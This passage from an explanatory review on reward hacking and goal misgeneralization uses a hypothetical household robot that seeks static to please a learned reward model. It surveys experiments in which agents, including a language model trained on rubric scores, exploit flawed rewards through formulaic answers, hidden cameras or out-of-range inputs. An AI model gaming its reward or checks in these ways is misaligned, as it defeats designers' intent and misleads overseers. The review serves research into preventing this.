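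The search for high-scoring strings supports the same conclusion. If Llama used the best string from that search in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be 13.35 and its average score would rise by only about 0.02. Always giving an answer from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of its ordinary outputs would raise the score far more for the same KL divergence.

This is fairly good evidence that heavy tails would not make a KL penalty fail for these two models. It is weaker evidence about the models' errors, because the researchers measured total scores and could not search every string. The researchers also expect some future rewards to be heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a stock-trading agent. Limiting those rewards to a fixed range would prevent the theorem from applying, but the agent would then ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

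Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, looked for a penalty that still works when rewards are heavy-tailed. They replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which can penalize large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. They proved that this penalty limits the reward a policy can gain from heavy tails. In experiments where they artificially made a reward's tails heavier, it kept the learned reward closer to the true one than a KL penalty did.

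### Hackable rewards

Another approach is to ask whether a learned reward could ever mislead an agent, however unlikely that is. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the learned and true rewards are hackable, an agent can increase its learned reward while its true reward falls.

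In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward for each room is 1. A proxy reward of 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is not hackable if the robot must choose one set of rooms and always clean that set. This proxy ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a set of rooms above one with a higher true reward.

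That changes if the robot can act randomly. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The reward that ignores the kitchen gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.5, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all small random variations of some policy, two reward functions avoid being hackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. Considering only policies that score nearly the best doesn't help, because those also include such variations.

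The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. A real living room only roughly meets these assumptions, but the theorem isn't needed to show that the household robot's rewards are hackable, because the reward model scores an hour with the tablet above an hour of tidying, while the designers prefer the reverse. The theorem implies that correcting the score for static would not be enough, because any remaining difference in how the two rewards rank policies would also make them hackable.

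This makes hackability a very strict test. A tiny disagreement about two policies that no agent would ever try counts as much as the tablet does. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

They also prove that if the agent has only a finite set of policies, some reward function that ranks them differently from the true reward is still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in this theorem. With only two policies, for example, another reward function must rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, so no such reward function exists. The corrected theorem excludes this case and similar ones.

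### Learned simulators and the safe planning horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the idea of hackable rewards to world models, the learned simulators that some agents use for planning. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world under the same reward function. The main theorem matches the earlier one. If the agent's policies include all small random variations of some policy, a simulator is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly, all policies are equally good in the simulator, or all are equally good in the real world.

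Since nearly every simulator fails this test, the paper also defines a weaker one that allows small mistakes. A simulator passes unless some policy is better than another by more than ε in the real world but worse by more than ε in the simulator. Whether it passes depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Agents often discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps if γ is 0.99.

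For rewards between 0 and 1, the simulator is sure to pass if the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Here δ is the simulator's largest error in the probability of any outcome, across all states and actions. If δ is 0.01 and ε is 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the simulator a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to only 101 steps. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ).

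Suppose the household robot plans an hour ahead, or 3,600 frames, and its designers accept an error of up to 1% of the maximum total reward. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, ε is 36. The simulator's probabilities would then have to be accurate to about 3 in a million for every state and action, including unfamiliar ones such as holding up the tablet. If the simulator is completely wrong about the tablet, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is only 37 frames, or 37 seconds.

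The formula also assumes that the reward function is correct, and the household robot's is not.

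## Experiments in which agents exploited a learned reward

Agents have exploited mistakes in learned rewards in video games, robot tasks, image generation and text generation. Researchers could detect this because they had a second measure of success, such as a game's score, that the agent never received. If the learned reward rises while the second measure falls, the agent is probably getting better at something its designers didn't want.

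### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score, and blacked out the part of the screen that displays it. The reward came from a network trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most runs, a program made the comparisons according to the points earned in each clip. Those comparisons contain no human errors, so the reward model's mistakes must come from how the network scored cases that the comparisons didn't settle.

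In the usual setup, the agent played for 100,000 steps, the program compared clips from that play, and the reward model trained on the new comparisons. This cycle repeated 500 times. The researchers also froze the finished reward model from each game's most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score fell steeply.

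Leike and colleagues reprint one of these graphs as an example of gaming a reward model. They write that a better reward model could in principle solve such problems, but that the difficulty of solving them in practice may be the approach's greatest weakness. They also cite several projects in which agents trained on learned rewards without this problem.

The frozen reward models had been trained on plenty of the old agent's play, and in most games their rewards matched the true score reasonably well on it. The new agent played differently and could reach situations that no comparison covered. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When the reward model kept training alongside the agent, reward hacking also occurred but was temporary, because comparisons of the new behavior soon corrected the reward.

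They attribute the loopholes to imprecise timing. The learned reward matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, so the model often gave about the right total but at the wrong moments. In a made-up example, picking up a key earns 100 points, and the player always takes five steps to reach it. A reward model that gives 20 for each step, and nothing for the key itself, predicts nearly all the comparisons correctly. But an agent can exploit this by taking four steps toward the key, turning back and starting again. Each approach earns 80 from the reward model, and the agent can repeat it forever, whereas the real game gives 100 once. Every screen along the way looks familiar, although the player never repeated the approach like this.

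Some failures came from the raters' preferences, which the reward model had learned, rather than from unfamiliar inputs. When people made the comparisons for Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the player died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the resulting agent was passive. In Pong and Breakout, people cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did better by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

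### Robots that fool an image classifier

A robot can also learn from examples of success. Engineers train a classifier to separate states in which the task is done from other states, and use its confidence as the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) tested this on three simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze, walking a four-legged "ant" to a target, and pushing an object with a robot arm. The classifier's examples of failure came from an agent that moved at random. The researchers compared this fixed classifier with their own method, which keeps retraining the classifier with the agent's latest states as new examples of failure. A third agent received a true signal of whether it had reached the goal.

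| Task | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The numbers are average final distances from the goal in a version of the task where the agent should be at the goal at every step. The ant starts 3 meters from its target, so it hardly got closer with the fixed classifier. In another version, where the ant only had to reach the goal once, it finished 3.93 meters away on average, farther than it started.

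Fu and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier, but the distances are weak evidence that this happened, because an ant that fails to learn to walk also ends up far from its goal. Even an ant trained on the true success signal, which it can't exploit, ended up 1.61 away.

Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, ran a similar comparison on a real robot arm that received only camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. The researchers supplied 80 images of success for each task. With a fixed classifier as its reward, the robot failed all ten trials on all three tasks. According to Singh and colleagues, a policy can reach states that are unlike the classifier's training data and that the classifier wrongly labels as successes. They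 add that only examples of failure from the entire state space would fully prevent this.

They also tried a version in which a person corrected the classifier during training. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the image taken since the last query that the classifier had rated most likely to be a success, and the person labeled it a success or a failure. The mug task took 25 labels, the cloth task 50 and the book task 75.

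| Task | Fixed classifier | With a person's labels | With labels and retraining on the robot's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Cloth | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Labeling a few dozen of the highest-scoring images raised the success rate from 0% to 60% on one task and to 100% on another. This is better evidence that the robot was fooling the classifier, because it suggests that many of those images had falsely high scores. Some labels may have helped by adding new examples of success instead. But when the researchers asked for labels on the images the classifier was least certain about, the robot improved less, so the main problem seems to have been confident mistakes.

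*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) gives examples of "reward delusions", its term for large overestimates of reward in states far from the labeled data. The reward models scored images of three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker, a robot arm lifting a toy banana, and the same arm stacking one block on another. The labels were the true rewards from 50 runs of each of the first two tasks and 200 runs of the third. These runs came from all stages of an expert's training, from random movement to skilled behavior, so the data included both failures and successes.

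The agents found a different loophole in each task:

- The walker struck a walking pose and stood still.
- The lifting arm dropped the banana but kept its high reward, because its hand was outside the camera's view.
- The stacking arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

Of these experiments, the third is the most similar to the example of the household robot's tablet. The reward model gave a high score to an image in which the arm hid every block, even though such an image doesn't show whether the blocks are stacked. The network may have learned to treat covered blocks as a sign of success because the arm often partly covers the blocks when it succeeds. The policy received positions instead of images, so it learned to hide the blocks without receiving the images that earned the reward.

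Xu and Denil tested their diagnosis by training a second network to recognize images like those in the reward model's training data. When an image looked too unfamiliar, the system replaced the predicted reward with zero. The second network flagged images as unfamiliar as soon as the lifting arm's hand left the view. Agents trained this way lifted the banana about as well as agents trained on the true reward, so the unfamiliar images were a large part of the problem. Using the lowest score from several reward models, each trained from different initial weights, helped the walker at first. Its performance soon deteriorated because, according to Xu and Denil, none of the models made reliable predictions on the new images.

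### Reward models that pass their tests

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports failures that all occurred despite the reward models' high accuracy on ordinary test data. The researchers trained reward models for three simulated tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. A program made the comparisons using the true reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

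| | Reacher | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

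In every task, the reward model scored the worse policy higher. Reinforcement learning had succeeded in finding behavior with a very high learned reward.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast. Its reward model received the speed of each joint, which has no direct effect on the true reward but happened to correlate slightly with it in the training data. That was enough because spinning reaches speeds far outside the training data. Suppose the model adds 0.1 to the reward for each unit of speed. If ordinary movements stay below 2 units, speed adds at most 0.2, and the test comparisons hardly reveal the mistake. An arm spinning at 50 units gets an extra 5 at every step. When Tien and colleagues removed the joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, the arm performed far better.

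The feeding robot's mistake involved a relevant measurement, the distance between spoon and mouth. In most training runs the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the reward rose as the spoon moved backward toward the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. For example, suppose the score is −x when the spoon is x centimeters in front of the mouth. This works as x falls from 30 to 0, but at 10 centimeters behind the mouth, x is −10 and the score is 10, higher than the score of 0 for feeding the person. So the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head, and even behind it.

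Tien and colleagues also used KL divergence to compare the states in the reward model's training data with those the policy visited. For Reacher, the divergence was much larger when the irrelevant measurements were present. In another test, they added mistakes and other imperfections to the comparisons. On the training states, rewards learned from this noisy data were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from clean data, but they were farther from it on the states the policies went on to visit. Higher validation accuracy didn't reliably produce better behavior. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

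A reward model can also fail because it lacks information. In one version of the feeding task, the researchers left the food out of the reward model's inputs but included the spoon. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth after spilling the food, and its success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food either.

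These experiments are the clearest demonstrations that agents can be drawn to inputs outside a reward model's training range, but they apply only partly to static. The reward models were small networks that took speeds and positions as input, and a simulated arm can move many times faster than anything in the training data. Pixel values have a maximum, so static could score highly this way only through a feature such as the speckle in the carpet example.

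### Image generators

Tuning an image generator on a learned reward often raises the score while making the pictures worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) systematically analyzes this problem for rewards based on beauty or human preference and for rewards based on matching the prompt. In every setting, over-optimized generators produced unrealistic visual artifacts that still scored highly. Adding a reward that favors artifact-free pictures made the results more realistic.

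*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) similarly describes scores rising for images that people consider worse or that contain undesirable patterns they notice. Engineers often stop training before the images collapse, but this doesn't fix the underlying cause. Both accounts concern flawed images rather than pure noise.

### Language models

In the classic 2022 experiment on language models, Gao and colleagues trained models against a learned reward and tracked a separate "gold" reward as the measure of true quality. The gold reward rose, peaked and then declined as optimization continued.

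Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a different kind of reward. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "uses clear language". A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained the open language model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with the inexpensive model GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 questions from a separate medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics. Both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded these answers.

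Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. Between steps 400 and 600 of the medical run, about 40% of all criteria passed the training judge but failed the stronger one.

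If the stronger judge were consistently stricter, that could explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not why one fell while the other rose. The stronger judge might still have made different mistakes as the answers changed. To check this, Yang and colleagues examined which criteria the training judge wrongly accepted and how the answers had changed. Both analyses suggested that the model was using formulaic shortcuts. Late in training, its answers became less varied and more like templates. The researchers illustrate such a shortcut with a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which would satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" whatever the answer says.

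The rubric experiment is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on human ratings, because its judge applied criteria that people or programs had written in advance. The answers were also ordinary text, even in the paper's "out-of-distribution" tests, which took their questions from a different source than the training questions. The experiment shows how far a model can exploit an imperfect score while still producing ordinary text.

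### How unfamiliar the exploited inputs were

The table orders the better-documented cases roughly by how far the exploited inputs lay from the reward model's training data. Only Tien and colleagues measured this distance directly, so most of the grades are judgments based on the descriptions.

| Case | What received the falsely high score | Distance from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-trained language model | Fluent, formulaic answers | Small |
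| Atari agents | Probably ordinary screens, at the wrong moments | Small |
| Simulated walker | A walking pose without movement | Small |
| Image generators | Pictures with unrealistic artifacts | Moderate |
| Simulated lifting and stacking | Images with the hand out of view or the blocks covered | Moderate |
| Reacher, feeding and scratching | Speeds or positions beyond the usual range | Large, but only in a few measurements |

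The robots trained with image classifiers as their reward are hard to place in the table. Singh and colleagues explain that a policy can reach states unlike the training data, but we can't tell from a success rate of 0% what those states looked like. The gibberish found by search, described earlier, would go below the last row, but the only task of the language model that wrote it was to raise the score.

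None of these experiments shows an agent seeking static because a model of human approval scored it highly. In most of them, the agent had no way to encounter static. An Atari player can't fill the screen with random pixels, and the simulated arm had no tablet. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the reward models would have scored static.

Image generators are an exception, since they control every pixel. If their reward models had scored static far above good pictures, tuning might have taught them to produce static. But a generator that almost never produces static would have had few chances to learn this by trial and error, so the reported artifacts are weak evidence that static is not an easy way to get a high score from those reward models.

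Human approval also played a smaller part in these experiments than in the tablet story. Programs supplied the labels in most of the Atari runs and in all the main experiments by Tien and colleagues, and Xu and Denil used the true reward. The failures are easier to interpret because careless raters can't have caused them. But human ratings contain additional mistakes, and Tien and colleagues found that noisy comparisons made the policies worse.

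### The noisy TV

In one well-known kind of experiment, agents do seek out random observations, but for a different reason. These agents receive a curiosity reward, which is high when they fail to predict what they will see next, to encourage them to explore. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used it in a simulated maze with nine rooms and a reward for reaching the last one. The agent typically learned to reach the goal every time with the curiosity reward, but never found it without that reward.

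The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. This is called the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent can always earn more curiosity reward by changing the channel because it can never predict what will come on.

Suppose the reward is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to what it then saw, and the television has 20 equally likely channels. Even a perfect predictor gives each channel a probability of 1/20, so every switch earns a reward of ln 20, or about 3.0. Walking down a familiar corridor earns almost nothing, because the agent has learned what comes next.

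Burda and colleagues used a television that changed channels, while later experiments used random pixels or colors. In *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells of a 30 by 30 grid each show 200 random black or white pixels, redrawn on every visit. The best prediction is 0.5 for each pixel, which is always wrong by 0.5, so even the best predictor's total error stays at √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent can learn what the cells in the other half look like. *CIG* (2026) describes a maze in which the floor in front of the agent takes on new random colors whenever the agent uses its "drop" action. The agent could keep earning curiosity reward by repeating that action instead of exploring the maze.

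The training method affects how strongly such noise attracts an agent. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that receives a novelty reward with one that learns to reach a given goal. The first agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television, even after it had discovered the goal. Its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with about 8% for the other agent, so the television distracted it without trapping it completely.

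These experiments make it more plausible that, as in the tablet story, ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to find a source of random observations and spend time there if the reward for them is high. They provide no evidence for the other part of the story, that a network trained on human ratings would score static highly. A curiosity reward is high for fresh static because fresh static really is unpredictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the error as confusing randomness that no amount of data can remove with something the agent has yet to learn.

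If the tablet showed one frozen frame of static, a curious agent would soon learn to predict it and stop earning reward from it, while the household robot's reward model would keep scoring it at 9 every second. With moving static, the curious agent would keep earning reward indefinitely, whereas new ratings could correct the robot's reward model.

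## Whether this is goal misgeneralization

Whether the tablet story counts as goal misgeneralization depends on which part of the robot learned the wrong thing and what feedback that part received. The CoinRun agent learned directly from a correct game score. The household robot may have two learned parts, a reward model trained on people's ratings and a policy trained on the reward model's scores. The reward model can give wrong scores even when people's ratings are right.

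### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralization: in a situation unlike those in training, the policy still acts in a goal-directed way, and it earns low reward under the reward function used in training.

To make "goal-directed" precise, they compare two explanations of the path that a policy takes. It may be an agent, which has some goal and heads for it, or a device, which follows some rule without a goal. Nobody knows in advance which goal an agent has, so the calculation averages over possible goals R:

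P(path | agent) = the sum over all R of P(path | R) × P(R)

A similar sum over possible rules gives the probability for a device. The policy counts as goal-directed if its paths are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device.

Suppose the household robot makes ten moves on a grid, choosing from four directions each time, and ends up at the tablet. A device that moves at random would take this exact path about once in a million attempts. Now suppose an agent is equally likely to have any of 100 goals, and an agent whose goal is to reach the tablet would take this path half the time. Even if agents with other goals never took it, the probability that an agent takes this path is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, about 5,000 times higher than for the random device.

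Langosco and colleagues tried this calculation in a small grid. One policy had learned to reach a goal in a fixed place and kept going there after the goal moved. The calculation gave it a 99.99% probability of being an agent. Another policy had memorized a single route and moved randomly everywhere else, and it got about 7%.

The calculation would be hard to apply to a real living room. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to define a useful set of possible goals and that the computation quickly becomes intractable. If the set includes only arrangements of furniture and toys, a robot that goes to the tablet seems to have no goal. If strange goals get a lot of weight, even a robot stuck in a corner seems to have the goal of standing there.

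Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learned function, not only to policies. It has four conditions:

- The feedback in training was correct.
- In the new situation, the system is still capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behavior does not achieve that goal.
- Its behavior does achieve some other goal.

A system is capable of a task if it can do the task well after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. The researchers call this definition provisional. A system can have a goal in their sense without representing it internally, as long as its behavior amounts to doing some task well. In their examples, they also require the task to be non-trivial, which rules out tasks such as standing in a corner.

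The definition by Langosco and colleagues does not include the condition about capability. Suppose every toy in a new home is too heavy for the robot to lift, and the robot goes to the tablet. Their definition could count this as goal misgeneralization. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because the robot could not have tidied the room.

### The agent that followed an anti-expert

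The main example from Shah and colleagues is an agent in a simulated 3D world with colored spheres. It earns positive reward for visiting the spheres in the correct order and negative reward for visiting a wrong one. The order changes in every episode, and the agent doesn't know it at the start. During training, the agent often shared the world with a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot.

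The researchers then replaced this bot with an "anti-expert", which always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, still getting around obstacles skillfully but collecting more and more negative reward. Its observations included the reward it had just received, so it had the information to notice its mistake. The researchers saw capability misgeneralization in a separate test, where they flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map.

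The agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored far below zero, while one that did nothing or moved at random would usually score 0 or 1. The training reward was correct, because the agent was rewarded only for visiting the right spheres and never for following a bot.

Correct feedback can leave an agent with the wrong goal even when the training data contain enough information to identify the right one. In another of the paper's examples, an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect the agent and destroy monsters but earn no points. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept prioritizing shields over apples. Its own actions had created the unfamiliar situation, just as the household robot creates one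 by fetching the tablet. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had also trained in situations where the monsters were gone, and it collected apples in them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes this kind of risk with two numbers, α and β. α is the probability that a training level distinguishes the true goal from a proxy, and β is the same probability for a level seen after training. The risky case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In the original CoinRun training, α was 0 because the coin was always at the end of the level.

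### A reward model on its own

Before anyone connects the household robot's reward model to a robot, it only takes in frames and returns scores, and it already gives static a 9. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't apply here, because the reward model takes no actions, so there is no path to explain. They also point out that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a network learns from labeled examples.

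The broader definition does apply. The ratings were correct, and the intended task was to predict them. A few rated frames of static would probably teach the model to score static low, so it is capable of the task in the paper's sense. The remaining condition is that it does some other task well. A model following the earlier carpet rule, 5s − 2, meets this condition because it measures speckle as accurately in static as in carpets. But a network might instead give static a 9 because of an accident of its initial weights, without following any consistent rule, in which case it has simply failed on an unfamiliar input.

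Engineers could check which of these has happened by scoring pictures of gravel, knitted sweaters and static of several densities. If the score rises with the amount of speckle in all of them, the network has learned to use speckle as a consistent substitute for cleanliness.

Even then, the word "goal" adds little, because the reward model isn't guiding any behavior yet. "Reward misgeneralization" fits better, because the ratings were correct and the network generalized badly from them. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models* lists it as a separate category of failure.

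### A planner that uses the reward model as its goal

Now suppose the robot is a planner that uses the reward model to choose among simulated plans. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses such an agent, PlaNet, to explain what an internally represented goal could be. At each timestep, PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plan. If its reward model has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, Ngo and colleagues would call those representations PlaNet's goals.

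A household robot built this way meets all four conditions from Shah and colleagues. The raters judged every frame correctly. The robot can tidy, and it would if someone corrected the score for static. Instead, it leaves the toys on the floor and skillfully brings static into view.

Ngo and colleagues point out that improving such an agent's simulator can make its behavior worse. Suppose an early simulator can't predict what the tablet looks like and produces a grey blur, which the reward model scores at 0. The robot then expects −240 from an hour with the tablet and 6,300 from tidying, so it tidies. With the same reward model and a better simulator that correctly predicts static, the robot expects 31,080 from the tablet and fetches it.

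The designers could easily miss this, because a better simulator also makes the robot drop fewer cups and plan shorter routes. In tests without a tablet, the upgrade would look like a clear success.

The planner's failure could arguably be called reward misspecification instead. Ngo and colleagues also apply that term to learned rewards, such as those that language models exploit by writing text that scores well but that people dislike. Giving static a score of 9 is a similar mistake. So within one paper, the same mistake in a reward model can count as misspecification when the reward model is used to train a separate policy, and as goal misgeneralization when it is part of the policy.

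This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a planner of this kind uses the reward model's scores to choose actions but doesn't learn its behavior from them. The only judgments people supplied were the ratings, which were correct, and the robot as a whole learned the wrong goal from them. Goal misgeneralization therefore seems the better label for the planner.

Another option is to call the failure reward model hacking. This name suits an agent that actually maximizes the reward model's score, and it identifies the faulty part. One objection is that the reward model is also a trained system that learned the wrong thing from correct labels, so the failure is still goal misgeneralization, but in a different network. Another is that the planner and the reward model are really one AI system with the wrong goal. Both objections seem right in the planner's case, but reward model hacking is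 still an accurate name for what the planning component does, while goal misgeneralization describes what the whole robot does.

### A policy that met static in training

A robot that learns by trial and error can end up with the same behavior because it happened to hold up the tablet during training and the high scores reinforced doing so.

For the policy, this is reward misspecification. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization by the score on the training reward, which is high for a policy that exploits a misspecified reward and low for one with a misgeneralized goal. The tablet robot scores 31,080 an hour on the reward that trained it, and it didn't have to generalize, because its training data included static. The condition about correct feedback also fails, because the robot received a 9 where its designers would have given a low score.

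However, the reward model did generalize badly, so the whole failure has two stages. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then also generalizes badly after training. The order is reversed in the tablet story, where the reward model's bad generalization comes before the policy's training and produces the misspecified reward.

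The Atari agents that exploited a frozen reward model, and the simulated arm that hid the blocks from its camera, belong to this type. An older example from OpenAI looks similar, but there the human supervisors made the mistake. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball, and the supervisors gave it high reward. More ratings from the same camera angle would only have reinforced their mistake, whereas more ratings of static would correct the household robot's reward model.

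For a trained policy, it is more useful to treat the policy and the reward model separately. When the designers correct the score for static, a planner stops choosing the tablet the next time it plans, but a trained policy keeps choosing it until further training changes the policy's own weights. Someone who regards the two networks as one system could still call the tablet behavior goal misgeneralization, since the system learned a wrong goal from correct ratings, but this hides the difference between the policy and the planner.

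Whether a behavior counts as goal misgeneralization can also change during training. Shah and colleagues consider an agent that never stops learning, and treat everything it has experienced so far as its training data. The agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it had learned to chop fast, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. All its feedback had been correct up to the point when the trees ran out, so the researchers count its behavior at that point as goal misgeneralization.

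By the same reasoning, static isn't yet in the household robot's training data the first time it raises the tablet. By the hundredth time, the data includes static, along with thousands of scores of 9. This experience strengthens the robot's wrong habit, whereas the tree agent's later experience corrected its goal.

### A policy that never met static

Suppose instead that the designers trained the policy in rooms without a tablet. The reward model would have scored static at 9, but no static appeared during the policy's training. The designers then put the robot in a home where a tablet is showing static, and the robot picks up the tablet and holds it in front of its camera.

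The reward model's score of 9 for static had no effect on the robot. The designers could copy the reward model, change only the score for static, from 9 to −9, and use the copy to train a second policy in the same rooms, with the same random numbers. Since no training frame contained static, the second policy would receive exactly the same rewards as the first. It would end up with identical weights, so its robot would also pick up the tablet.

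The cause must lie in the robot's training in the ordinary rooms. Perhaps it earned reward whenever it uncovered the speckled carpet, and so learned to bring speckled surfaces into view. If the scores in those rooms were correct and the robot can still tidy, this is goal misgeneralization, as in CoinRun. If the robot only waves the tablet around and drops it, this is capability misgeneralization.

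The reward model may have learned from the same carpets to score speckle highly, in which case both networks favor static for the same reason. But an experiment on CoinRun by Langosco and colleagues suggests that the two networks need not favor the same things. Their agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which helped train the actor by estimating how much reward would follow from each situation. The researchers examined whether the actor and the critic had learned the same substitute for the coin.

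To test the critic, the researchers compared its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the game's levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic gave its highest values to positions right next to the end wall, where the coin had always been in training. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had valued the wall too, it would have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. Instead of learning to value the coin, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

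This isn't surprising, because training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so the actor never went past it. The critic's low estimates for the far side couldn't affect what the actor learned, just as the reward model's score for static couldn't affect the household robot. The inputs that a reward model scores most highly therefore aren't a reliable guide to what a policy will seek after training.

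A policy that pursues reward itself is an exception, because it might discover the score of 9 after training and act on it. The score would then explain why the robot chose static, but not why it pursues reward.

Behavior alone can't show whether static occurred in training, so classifying a real failure takes records of the training data. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early language model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. If the raters had judged only answers to innocent questions, this could be goal misgeneralization, since the model would have learned to be informative in general. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the failure would come from the feedback itself. One of the developers guessed that raters had disagreed about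 such questions. Shah and colleagues conclude that the case is still unclear.

### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers often discuss the same question as a choice between outer and inner misalignment. Outer misalignment means that the training objective differs from what the designers want, and inner misalignment means that the trained system pursues something other than the training objective. Shah and colleagues describe outer misalignment as a gap between the ideal objective, which the designers have in mind, and the design objective, which they use to build the system. They describe inner misalignment as a gap between the design objective and the revealed objective, which best describes the system's behavior.

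For the household robot, the ideal objective is a tidy room and the revealed one is static in front of the camera. The design objective could be either the reward model's score or the raters' approval, and the story doesn't specify which. The misalignment is outer if it is the score, which the robot achieves very well, and inner if it is the raters' approval, which the robot fails to achieve.

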